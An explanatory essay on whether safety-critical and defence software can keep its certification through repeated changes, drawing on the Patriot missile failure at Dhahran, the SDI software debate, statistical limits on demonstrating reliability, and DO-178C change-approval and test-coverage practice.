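# Can safety-critical and defence software still be certified after many programmers have changed it many times?

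## What certification claims, and how a later change can undo it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill people, such as the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces, shuts down a nuclear reactor or tracks incoming missiles. Before such code enters service, an authority usually has to accept it. For an airliner or a power reactor this is a regulator, and for a weapon it is often the armed service itself. The acceptance happens once, but the software stays in use for decades while other programmers correct it, extend it and move it onto new computers. Engineers have long disagreed about how much of the original acceptance still holds after these changes.

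Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on stated evidence, that a named version of a system is safe enough for a named use. Strictly speaking, the approval stops applying as soon as the version, the use or the evidence changes.

### What an approval covers

Engineers use "baseline" to mean the exact version of the code, documents and test results that was approved. If a programmer changes one line, the result is a different baseline, and the old test results are from a program that is no longer running.

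The limits on use are just as strict. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the applicant has to show that a catastrophic failure will not occur in service. That conclusion holds only if the manufacturer builds the airplane to the approved design and the airline operates and maintains it by approved procedures.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes all certification as scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies claims about its safety. Some of this evidence concerns the product, such as tests, and some concerns how people built it, such as the developers' qualifications. Rushby points out that where an industry certifies against a standard, the argument linking evidence to claims usually goes unrecorded. The committee that wrote the standard presumably debated the argument,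 but the standard lists only the evidence to produce. An engineer who cannot see what a piece of evidence was meant to show will struggle to tell whether a later change has invalidated it.

Rushby also explains that the FAA certifies complete aircraft and engines, but never software alone, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems that their designers thought were separate. A small edit to one program can therefore reopen safety questions about equipment that nobody changed.

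A specification states precisely what the software must do, and engineers test the software against it or prove that the software meets it. Software can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. An interlock was meant to stop the pilot using reverse thrust in the air, and its specification treated turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The runway was wet, so the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn. The software withheld reverse thrust, as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway. Jackson warns that he has simplified the story, but it is consistent with Rushby's conclusion, drawn from incident reports and anecdotal evidence, that essentially all flight software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming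 errors.

After a change, engineers usually begin with regression tests, which they run again to see whether something that worked has stopped working. Jackson calls using automated regression tests a mark of competence, and he is equally clear about their limits. A steel beam that holds one tonne will very probably hold 999 kilograms, but software is not continuous in this way, and a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. A regression suite also contains only the cases that somebody thought of, usually with the original use in mind.

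All these terms come from software that people write line by line. A learned control policy is a controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Its baseline can be a particular set of numerical weights with its documents and test results, but further training can change those weights all at once, without a programmer choosing the individual edits.

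### One in a billion

Civil aviation regulators put a number on "safe enough". The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. No single failure may cause such a condition, and the condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Regulators offer the figure as an aid to engineering judgement, and meeting it does not by itself show that a design is safe enough.

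Rushby reproduces two derivations of the one-in-a-billion-per-hour rate for each potentially catastrophic failure condition. In the first, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten such conditions apiece, there are 100 conditions, and at that rate each has about a 1% chance of occurring in the life of the fleet. The second derivation starts from the accident record of aircraft built before software was common. They had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those were due to system failures, or one in ten million hours. Dividing that by the same 100 conditions again gives one in a billion.

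Both derivations concern aircraft systems. Nobody measures the figure for the software inside them, because a software error differs from a failure such as a pump wearing out, whose frequency engineers can estimate. A mistake in a program is in every copy from the day of delivery and causes harm whenever the right circumstances arise. The FAA therefore does not count errors as failures, although it recognises that errors can cause them. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and allows the applicant to rely instead on planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. This work is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm, and the grades of rigour are called assurance levels.

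Rushby calls this a conundrum because the target is a failure rate while the evidence is about correctness, and it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness yields a lower failure rate. He roughly guesses, from a handful of incidents, that recent aircraft software fails about once in ten million hours, a hundred times the target rate, or even more often.

Testing cannot close a gap of that size. Jackson notes that to claim a failure rate of one input in a thousand with 99% confidence, a developer needs about 5,000 tests with no failures. If the tests turn up ten bugs, the developer needs closer to 20,000 more tests without one. Flight hours and test inputs are different units, but one in a thousand is still very far from one in a billion. So nobody can measure the failure rate before and after a change and compare the two. The case for the new version has to rest on reasoning about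 what the change did, and the Patriot missile system shows how that reasoning can go wrong.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. The main official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO staff interviewed the officials who maintained the software and examined its assembly-language programs.

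The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. To avoid detection, a battery was supposed to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, batteries stood in fixed positions and faced missiles arriving at about Mach 5. The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, modified the software six times during the war. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper relying here on a congressional hearing, reports that in 1990 the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, took less than a week to assess the modification for intercepting Scuds and incorporate it into a program of over a million lines.

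The error began with the clock in the battery's computer, which counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal expansion, so the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds (Arnold, 1996, *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*). GAO's figure for the same running time is 0.3433 seconds.

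After the radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile will be next and searches only a limited region around that point, called the range gate. If nothing appears there, the system drops the target. Officials told GAO that the Patriot would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more. GAO reports how the error grew as follows.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
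|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Tracking fails after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100. Arnold uses a Scud speed of 1,676 metres per second and gets a shift of "more than half a kilometer" (about 575 metres). GAO's figure of 687 metres implies a speed nearer 2,000 metres per second, which does not match the 3,750 miles per hour in its own text. Either distance is several times the shift at which tracking fails, so the discrepancy does not affect the outcome.

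Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992). To predict where a missile will be next, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since start-up. If it converts both clock readings with the same slightly wrong value of 0.1, both come out about a third of a second low after 100 hours, and subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. The remaining error is a trivial one part in a million of the interval.

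Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, found that at least one of the wartime modifications had introduced a subroutine for converting clock time more accurately. The program needed the subroutine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not inserted the call in all of them. The software was therefore subtracting a time converted by the old, less accurate method from one converted by the new method.

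Suppose two pulses arrive exactly one second apart, 100 hours after start-up. If the software uses the old conversion for both, the readings are 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds, and the difference is one second to within a millionth. If it uses the old conversion for the earlier pulse and the new one for the later, the difference is 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds. The software then predicts the Scud's position about a third of a second's flight too far ahead. On this account, the battery would have been better off with the old conversion throughout.

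GAO does not mention the partial change and Skeel does not name his informants, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the arithmetic. Skeel's account is still more convincing, because the drift alone does not explain a tracking failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, reports that a safety engineer asked why the software needed to keep time over 100 hours to locate a missile, and treats the use of time since start-up as a design fault in itself. Skeel's explanation, the mixed subtraction, answers the engineer's question. Skeel also reports serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so correct tracking might not have saved the barracks.

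On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift of the range gate after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

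### How a change undoes an approval

GAO does not describe how the Army approved each version, so we can learn little about certifiers from this case. But it does show three separate ways a change can undo an approval.

A change can break something elsewhere. The new subroutine was more accurate than the code it replaced, and it would have passed a test on its own. The error appeared in a subtraction that had worked only because both of its inputs were wrong by the same amount. GAO's table lists a shift of 7 metres after one hour, about a twentieth of the shift that loses a target, so ordinary regression tests that restarted the system before each run would probably have missed the problem. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

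A change can also invalidate an assumption behind the evidence, even if the code stays the same. The Patriot was originally designed to run for a few hours at one site, but the Army then used it differently. Ladkin observes that GAO never says whether the requirements contained a limit on running time. If they did not, nobody could have checked the new deployment against a stated limit. Jackson proposes that developers state every unjustified assumption in the case for the system, so that it is clear who has to make it true. Army officials made such an assumption in 1991, that users would not run the batteries for so long, without asking the users.

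Finally, people can make a change incompletely. In the Patriot's software, half a dozen places needed the new conversion and only some got it. Unlike programmers who overlook a side effect, these programmers knew what they wanted to do but lost track of where they had to do it. The danger presumably grows with the size of the program and the number of people who have left since it was written. Skeel notes that the Patriot's software was already about 20 years old.

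Engineers have proposed four ways of dealing with this. The first is to trust software only on its record in use, so each new version needs a new record. The second, used in civil aviation, is to approve one change after another through a controlled process, in which engineers study what each change can affect and renew the evidence it undermines. The third comes from people who work on formal proof, who hold that programmers can redo the proof whenever they change the code. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by machine, that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The fourth is to confine change to parts of the system that cannot do harm, using partitions that stop one part's faults from disturbing another's memory or timing, and runtime monitors that switch to a simpler backup before the system crosses a safety limit.

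## The view that trust must be earned in use, version by version

The best-known argument for trusting software only on its record in use was about a system that could never have had such a record. In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for satellites, sensors and weapons that would destroy ballistic missiles in flight. On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel advising on its computing. He had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons as such. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained in eight short essays why nobody would be able to trust the SDI software.

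### Why software becomes reliable only after release

Parnas began with continuity, which Jackson's steel beam has and software lacks. Engineers can test a continuous system at a few points and infer what happens in between. Computer hardware is not continuous either, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit in every state. Software lacks this repetition too. Dividing a program into modules helps, because a programmer can analyse a small module completely, but combinations of modules that nobody thought through still cause surprises.

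Parnas argued that so much software works well enough to use because programming is a trial-and-error craft. Programmers don't expect a program to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it. Managers release it when the rate of finding new errors has slowed to a level they can accept, and the corrections continue in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable", he wrote.

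Parnas thought that some modification makes software trustworthy, but he did not think modification harmless. Correcting old problems often creates new ones, because a programmer has to remember so much about what each piece of data means. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires extensive ground tests and then flight tests in conditions close to battle. In his account, software earns trust through realistic use, correction and more realistic use, so a correction has not earned trust until people have used the corrected software in realistic conditions.

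Missile defence software could not go through even one cycle of use and correction. It would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the attack, on a network that the enemy might already have damaged. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the battle would end before anyone could correct the software. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

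### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were exaggerating their expertise to help the campaign against SDI. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a reply he drafted for a group of colleagues, argues that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million lines of correct code, or 100 million, or any other number. Its example of success is AT&T's electronic telephone switching program, which it puts at close to 50 million lines.

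They were right that no such principle exists, but Parnas had not claimed that one did. He doubted that anyone could know the code was good enough, and a program can be correct even if nobody has grounds to believe it is.

The telephone example is weaker than it looks. In an earlier draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy put the AT&T program at about 10 million instructions and wrote that it worked when the company turned it on, though it had never been tested end to end. Instructions and lines are different units, but a fivefold difference between two drafts, neither with a source, suggests that the group did not know the program well. A telephone network carries real calls from its first day, so its engineers can see failures and correct them, which is the cycle Parnas described, whereas a missile defence would meet its first real load in the only battle it ever fought.

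McCarthy's better argument was that programmers can test software in simulated environments more demanding than the real one. They can also prove parts of a program correct and have a computer check the proofs. Many existing programs already contain code for emergencies too dangerous to stage. McCarthy added that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. The Pentagon's SDI office also relied on simulation. In *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), Commander James Offutt, the office's deputy director for battle management, conceded that current programming techniques would "probably" not be reliable, but he was convinced that simulation could supply realistic tests.

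Simulation finds places where a program departs from its programmers' assumptions, but it usually misses errors in the assumptions themselves, because the people who write the simulator tend to share them. Parnas's point was that the assumptions about enemy weapons might be wrong when an attack came. The Patriot missile system is a small-scale example. Its engineers expected batteries to run for a few hours, and a simulator built on that expectation would not have run for a hundred hours.

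Parnas's argument about confidence was therefore the stronger one. His claim that software becomes reliable *only* through corrections in the field is harder to accept as it stands, because he supported it with experience and no measurements. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990), a master's thesis, repeats analysts' estimates that a correction has a 5% to 50% chance of introducing a new error. If each correction removes one error and sometimes adds one, a team needs about 105 corrections to clear 100 errors at the low end and about 200 at the high end. Correction therefore still reduces the number of errors if the estimates hold as the program ages, but studies of code decay put that in doubt. Any new error is also still unknown, unlike the corrected one, which had usually appeared in use.

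### Three billion hours

Butler and Finelli, both of NASA's Langley Research Center, stated the argument for a record in use statistically in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They supposed that a program handles K inputs an hour and that each input has the same small chance p of causing a failure. The chance of running for t hours without failure is then (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

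This formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the software has run for T hours without failing. We can reasonably reject any value of λ that would make such a run happen less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, so T hours without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/T.

Civil aviation's target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the required failure-free operating time is three billion hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 8 hours a day, accumulates 17.5 million hours a year and would need about 170 years to reach that total. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or 270 years.

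Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, made much the same point in 1993 with a Bayesian argument, in which the assessor puts a probability distribution on the unknown failure rate. If the assessor starts with no view about the rate and then sees T hours without failure, the chance of t more hours without failure is T/(T + t). After ten years without failure, the chance of another ten is only one half.

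These figures are for software that never changes. If each new version needs its own record of use, the bound depends on how long a version stays in service. The results below are for the same fleet of 6,000 aircraft, with no failures.

| Time before the next version | Clean hours for that version | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.4 million | one in 1.5 million hours |
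| 1 year | 17.5 million | one in 5.8 million hours |
| 5 years | 88 million | one in 29 million hours |
| 20 years | 350 million | one in 117 million hours |
| 171 years | 3 billion | one in a billion hours |

Even a version that ran for twenty years would fall short of the target by a factor of more than eight. A new version would have no record, and the evidence would come from its first passenger flights. The rule also discourages repair, because an airline that fixes a known fault loses the old version's record. Preferring the old version does make some sense, though. When Airbus recalled A320-family jets in November 2025, most of them went back to the previous release of the affected software.

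Parnas hoped that correcting software in use would gradually improve it. Butler and Finelli tested this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers have found and fixed. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs with one bug removed, 0.26% with three removed and 0.077% with six removed. The first few corrections reduced failures much more than the later ones, because common errors appear first.

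For a flight control program that takes ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight means about 2.8 failures in every 10¹⁵ inputs. The trend in the data implied that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The cycle of use and correction improves software, but it cannot demonstrate reliability anywhere near aviation's target.

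Some designers hoped to avoid this arithmetic by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the computers vote. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, a system running once a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. Knight and Leveson tested this by running 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing independence at the level aviation needs would take at least as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

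Software that acts only occasionally avoids most of the problem. A reactor's protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so one simulated emergency can stand for months or years of service. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system receiving ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while a system receiving one input a month needs 16 days. By the same reasoning as before, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in 10,000, and a team could repeat the tests for every new version. The simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones, and the testers need an independent way to check whether each response was correct.

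### Carrying part of the record over

Counting operating experience from zero after each change assumes that the old version's record is no evidence about the new one. Few engineers believe this, and some regulators explicitly reject it. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for a new medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one.

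In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how far the belief that a new system is at least as reliable as the old one can support a claim about its reliability. Their main case is a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with a new one doing the same job in the same conditions. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed in an emergency. The assessor gives a confidence c that this probability is no higher for the new system than for the old one, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that statement.

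Suppose the assessor knows that the old system's probability of failure is p, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the new system is no worse, its probability of failure is at most p. If it is worse, it could fail every time. Its expected probability of failure is therefore at most cp + (1 − c), or 1 − c(1 − p).

With p at one in 10,000 and c at 90%, the bound is about 0.1. Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so the old record hardly matters. If c is 99.9%, the bound is about 0.0011, still eleven times p.

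A modest amount of testing lowers this bound a great deal, because a system that fails often will not pass many tests. Littlewood and colleagues give a formula for a system that has passed n tests. With the same figures (p at one in 10,000 and c at 90%), 1,000 successful tests lower the bound on the expected probability of failure from 0.1 to about 0.00014. With no prior belief, 1,000 successful tests show only that the probability of failure is below 0.003, at 95% confidence. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but the old evidence clearly helps.

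The same reasoning shortens the 170 years. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a new version of flight software fails no more than once in a billion hours. After T hours without a failure, the remaining doubt can add at most about 0.04/T to the expected hourly failure rate. This addition falls to one in a billion after about 40 million hours, which the fleet of 6,000 aircraft would fly in a little over two years. If the assessor is 99% sure, eleven weeks are enough.

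The difficulty is being 90% sure of such a low rate in the first place. No fleet has measured it for the old version either, and an old version that has run for 350 million hours without failure supports a claim of only about one failure in 117 million hours. Believing that the new version is no worse allows the old evidence to be applied to it, but does not make that evidence stronger.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. This gives optimistic answers, although the assessor might expect it to err on the safe side. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. If the assessor starts from this distribution, 1,000 tests of the new system without a failure practically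 rule out the bad case, and the expected probability of failure falls to about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the new system is better, and its bad case is one failure in 1,000 demands. A system with that failure rate passes 1,000 tests more than a third of the time, so the tests do not rule it out. The expected probability of failure is about 0.00005, five times what the shortcut gives. Moderately unreliable software is harder to detect by testing than very unreliable software, so an improvement can make the test results less informative.

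### Growing a fleet on its own record

A new aircraft type or an autonomous car has no predecessor whose safety record could be used as evidence, and its makers usually begin with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, proposed a way to keep the risk within a limit at each stage. Safe operation so far supports a claim about safety over a limited period ahead, the operator expands by no more than that claim allows, and the new operation supports the next claim.

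A simplified calculation shows why small steps help. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a design has no dangerous fault, and make no assumption about how bad a fault would be. After T hours without a failure, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next T hours is about 2.6%, compared with one half for an assessor who started with no view. Over only the next T/10 hours, the worst-case chance is about 0.4%.

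The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than operation, and it may be mistaken. Strigini (2025) gave an example in workshop slides in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. This risk falls quickly as the model completes safe flights, because a model that crashes on average once in 100 flights would almost certainly crash within the first 1,000.

 

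The weakness of this approach is that the evidence comes from people exposed to the risk. In Strigini's example, there is roughly a 10% chance that the model is bad and crashes during those 1,000 flights. Starting with a small fleet limits how many people are exposed before anyone discovers that the model is bad. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that regulators should explicitly include this doubt when they estimate the risk of a new system. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where thorough and costly checks before service turned out badly wrong.

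### When the old record does not transfer

These methods all need the future to resemble the past in particular ways, one of which is that conditions stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the example of an autonomous car that stays in one city while the seasons change. Even with identical software, safe driving in autumn and winter is not automatically representative of spring and summer. An assessor with good reasons to think that summer is no more dangerous can count some of the winter record, but that judgement needs its own evidence.

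The simple formulas also assume that each hour or each demand is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. This was not true of the Patriot, whose error grew with the time since its last restart, so testers could have learned almost nothing about the hundredth hour from any number of eight-hour runs. Butler and Finelli noted that if the chance of failure varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in a mission, which takes even more testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed how an assessor can build doubt about independence into the calculation, though the assessor still has to say how large that doubt is.

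Operators also have to notice failures and record them in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in an autonomous car that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. If the log records only that a failure happened, an assessor cannot tell which kind it was. They found that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Some failures are also hard to identify, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

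The hardest assumption to justify is that an assessor can be confident a change has not made things worse. Before the attack on Dhahran, an assessor would probably have been very confident that the Patriot's new time conversion was an improvement. The general estimate that 5% to 50% of corrections introduce an error also suggests that an assessor who knows only that a competent team fixed a bug should not claim 99% confidence.

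Small doubts add up over a long series of changes. If an assessor is 99% sure that each change did not make the software worse, and the doubts are independent, the chance that none of 50 changes did is about 61%. At 99.9% for each change, it is about 95%. Operating the software between changes can restore some of the lost confidence, but software that changes every few months gets little operating time per version. To claim 99.9% for a single change, the assessor needs to know what the change could have affected, which a record of safe flights with the previous version does not show.

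## The view that a controlled process can approve every change: civil avionics

Civil aviation regulators approve each change through a controlled process before the new version flies, rather than waiting for that version to build up a record. The main document behind that process is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards body, issued it in December 2011 after more than six years of committee work with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Earlier editions date from 1982, 1985 and 1992, and manufacturers still maintain software that regulators approved under them.

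Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), DO-178C is one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, and a developer who chooses it must meet every applicable objective. The standard's stated purpose is to guide the production of software "that performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety" that the regulations require.

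### Five levels of evidence

Before anyone writes the code, safety engineers assess the worst that could happen if each aircraft function failed. Their assessment sets the software's assurance level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet and document. For example, at levels A to D every high-level requirement must have a test. For some objectives, someone outside the development team must do the checking. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to avionics developers, gives these totals.

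| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it requires an independent checker for 25 more objectives. Most of the extra rigour above level C therefore comes from having a second person check work that developers may check themselves at level C. This helps when programmers change, because an independent checker can compare the code with the written requirement without having to trust the programmer.

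### Requirements, code and tests

Developers write high-level requirements from the requirements of the aircraft system, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They also record which requirement each piece of code implements and which tests check it. These links, called traceability, let a programmer who arrives twenty years later look up why a line of code exists and which tests to run after changing it.

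Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that testing the requirements is not enough because the code may do things the requirements leave out. The tests may never run that code, which could act unexpectedly in flight.

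Two programmers can also write different code for the same requirement. In one example from the tutorial, the code must detect a red stop light. One programmer checks whether the red lamp is on, and another checks that neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. Hayhurst and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, and the versions agree whenever exactly one lamp is lit. If the power fails and all the lamps are dark, only the second version reports a red light. A programmer who replaces one version with the other can therefore change the program's behaviour in a case the requirement does not mention.

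The coverage that a developer needs depends on the level:

- At levels A to C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once.
- At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.
- At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, and a decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests.

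In an invented example, an aircraft's software controls the ground spoilers, which are wing panels that rise after landing to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The software raises them when "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means that the pilot has armed them, B that the wheels are turning and C that the landing gear is compressed. This decision has three conditions and needs four tests.

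| Test | A: armed | B: wheels turning | C: gear compressed | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the level B rule, since the decision is true in one and false in the other, but a program that ignored the wheels and the landing gear would pass them. Trying every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, for which MC/DC needs about 11.

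### One change, from problem report to approval

Suppose an airline reports that an aircraft bounced on landing, the crew pushed the thrust levers forward to climb away, and the spoilers rose. The developer opens a problem report, which describes the fault and stays open until somebody resolves it. The engineers choose to add condition D, that the thrust levers are at idle, so the decision becomes "A and (B or C) and D".

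The next step is the change impact analysis, which the FAA expects to determine the extent of the change, its effects, and the checks that will show that the software still does its job and complies. For the spoilers, the engineers would follow the recorded links from the new requirement to the code and its tests. They would check which other programs use the spoiler command, and whether the computer still has enough time for its other tasks when it reads another input. The safety engineers would also have to consider that a faulty lever sensor could now keep the spoilers down after a normal landing. Another problem arises if the lever signal comes from software developed to a lower assurance level than the spoiler software.

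The engineers then repeat the checks that the analysis identified. They can keep the four old tests with D set to true, because the expected outcomes are the same. They have to set D explicitly, since tests 1 and 4 would fail if the test equipment left it false. They also need a fifth test to show that D affects the outcome. The obvious choice is test 1 with D false, in which the spoilers should stay down.

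These five tests catch several likely mistakes. If the programmer wrote "or D" instead of "and D", the spoilers would rise whenever the levers were at idle, and tests 2 and 3 would fail. Test 5 would fail if the programmer forgot to add D, or misplaced a bracket and wrote "A and (B or (C and D))".

Complete coverage does not prove that the logic is right, even for four conditions. Whether the tests catch the bracket mistake can depend on the choice of one test. The engineer could have based the fifth test on test 4 instead, with A and C true and B and D false. The five tests would still give full MC/DC and pass, both on the correct code and on the code with the misplaced bracket. But in the faulty version the spoilers still rise with the levers forward whenever the wheels are turning, which may be what the airline reported.

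At level B, the rule on decisions would not require any test with D false, because the old tests already make the decision come out both true and false. The engineers would have to rely on a test written for the new requirement.

No choice of tests would reveal a wrong requirement. In test 3 the pilot has armed the spoilers, but the wheels are not turning and the landing gear is not compressed, so the expected result is that the spoilers stay down. An aircraft that touches down lightly on a very wet runway, as the A320 at Warsaw did, could be in that state while on the ground. The requirement treats that state as flight, so the software would keep the spoilers down and the test would pass. A missing requirement is even harder to find. If nobody thought of a condition, it has no code and no test, so neither kind of coverage shows a gap.

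When the checks are complete, the code, documents and results become the new baseline. Airlines can load some software into equipment already on the aircraft. The FAA expects protection against corrupted or partial loading, and a part number that people can check after loading to tell which baseline is on board.

The manufacturer also has to classify the change. Under aviation law, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the characteristics that bear on airworthiness, and every other change is major. A regulator examines a major change more closely, while an approved manufacturer can often handle a minor one under its own procedures. The manufacturer's own impact analysis therefore influences how much outside scrutiny the change gets. *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum from the European regulator EASA, included procedures for overseeing impact analyses used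 in this way. Finally, the developer summarises the analysis in the documents it submits for approval.

### Software approved under an older edition

Much of the software that needs changing is older than DO-178C. The FAA's guidance and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) have almost the same rules for such software. The developer first reviews the software's service history, including safety problems, mandatory corrections and open problem reports, and plans how to resolve any that could affect safety in the new installation. The developer also has to correct known weaknesses in how the software was developed.

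The next step is to check the level. The 1985 edition used levels 1 to 3 instead of A to E, and software developed to its level 2 now counts as level B, C or D. If the old level is too low for the new use, the developer has to upgrade the whole development baseline, including its processes. If the level is high enough and the code does not need to change, the original approval can stand.

If the code needs to change, the developer must do an impact analysis but may still work to the edition of DO-178 used for the original approval, even if it dates from 1985. One condition is that the developer has maintained, and can still use, the original plans, processes and development environment. Another is that any special techniques, such as formal methods, follow processes that the regulator accepted on an earlier project. A developer that cannot meet the conditions must bring its processes up to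 DO-178C and make all its changes under them.

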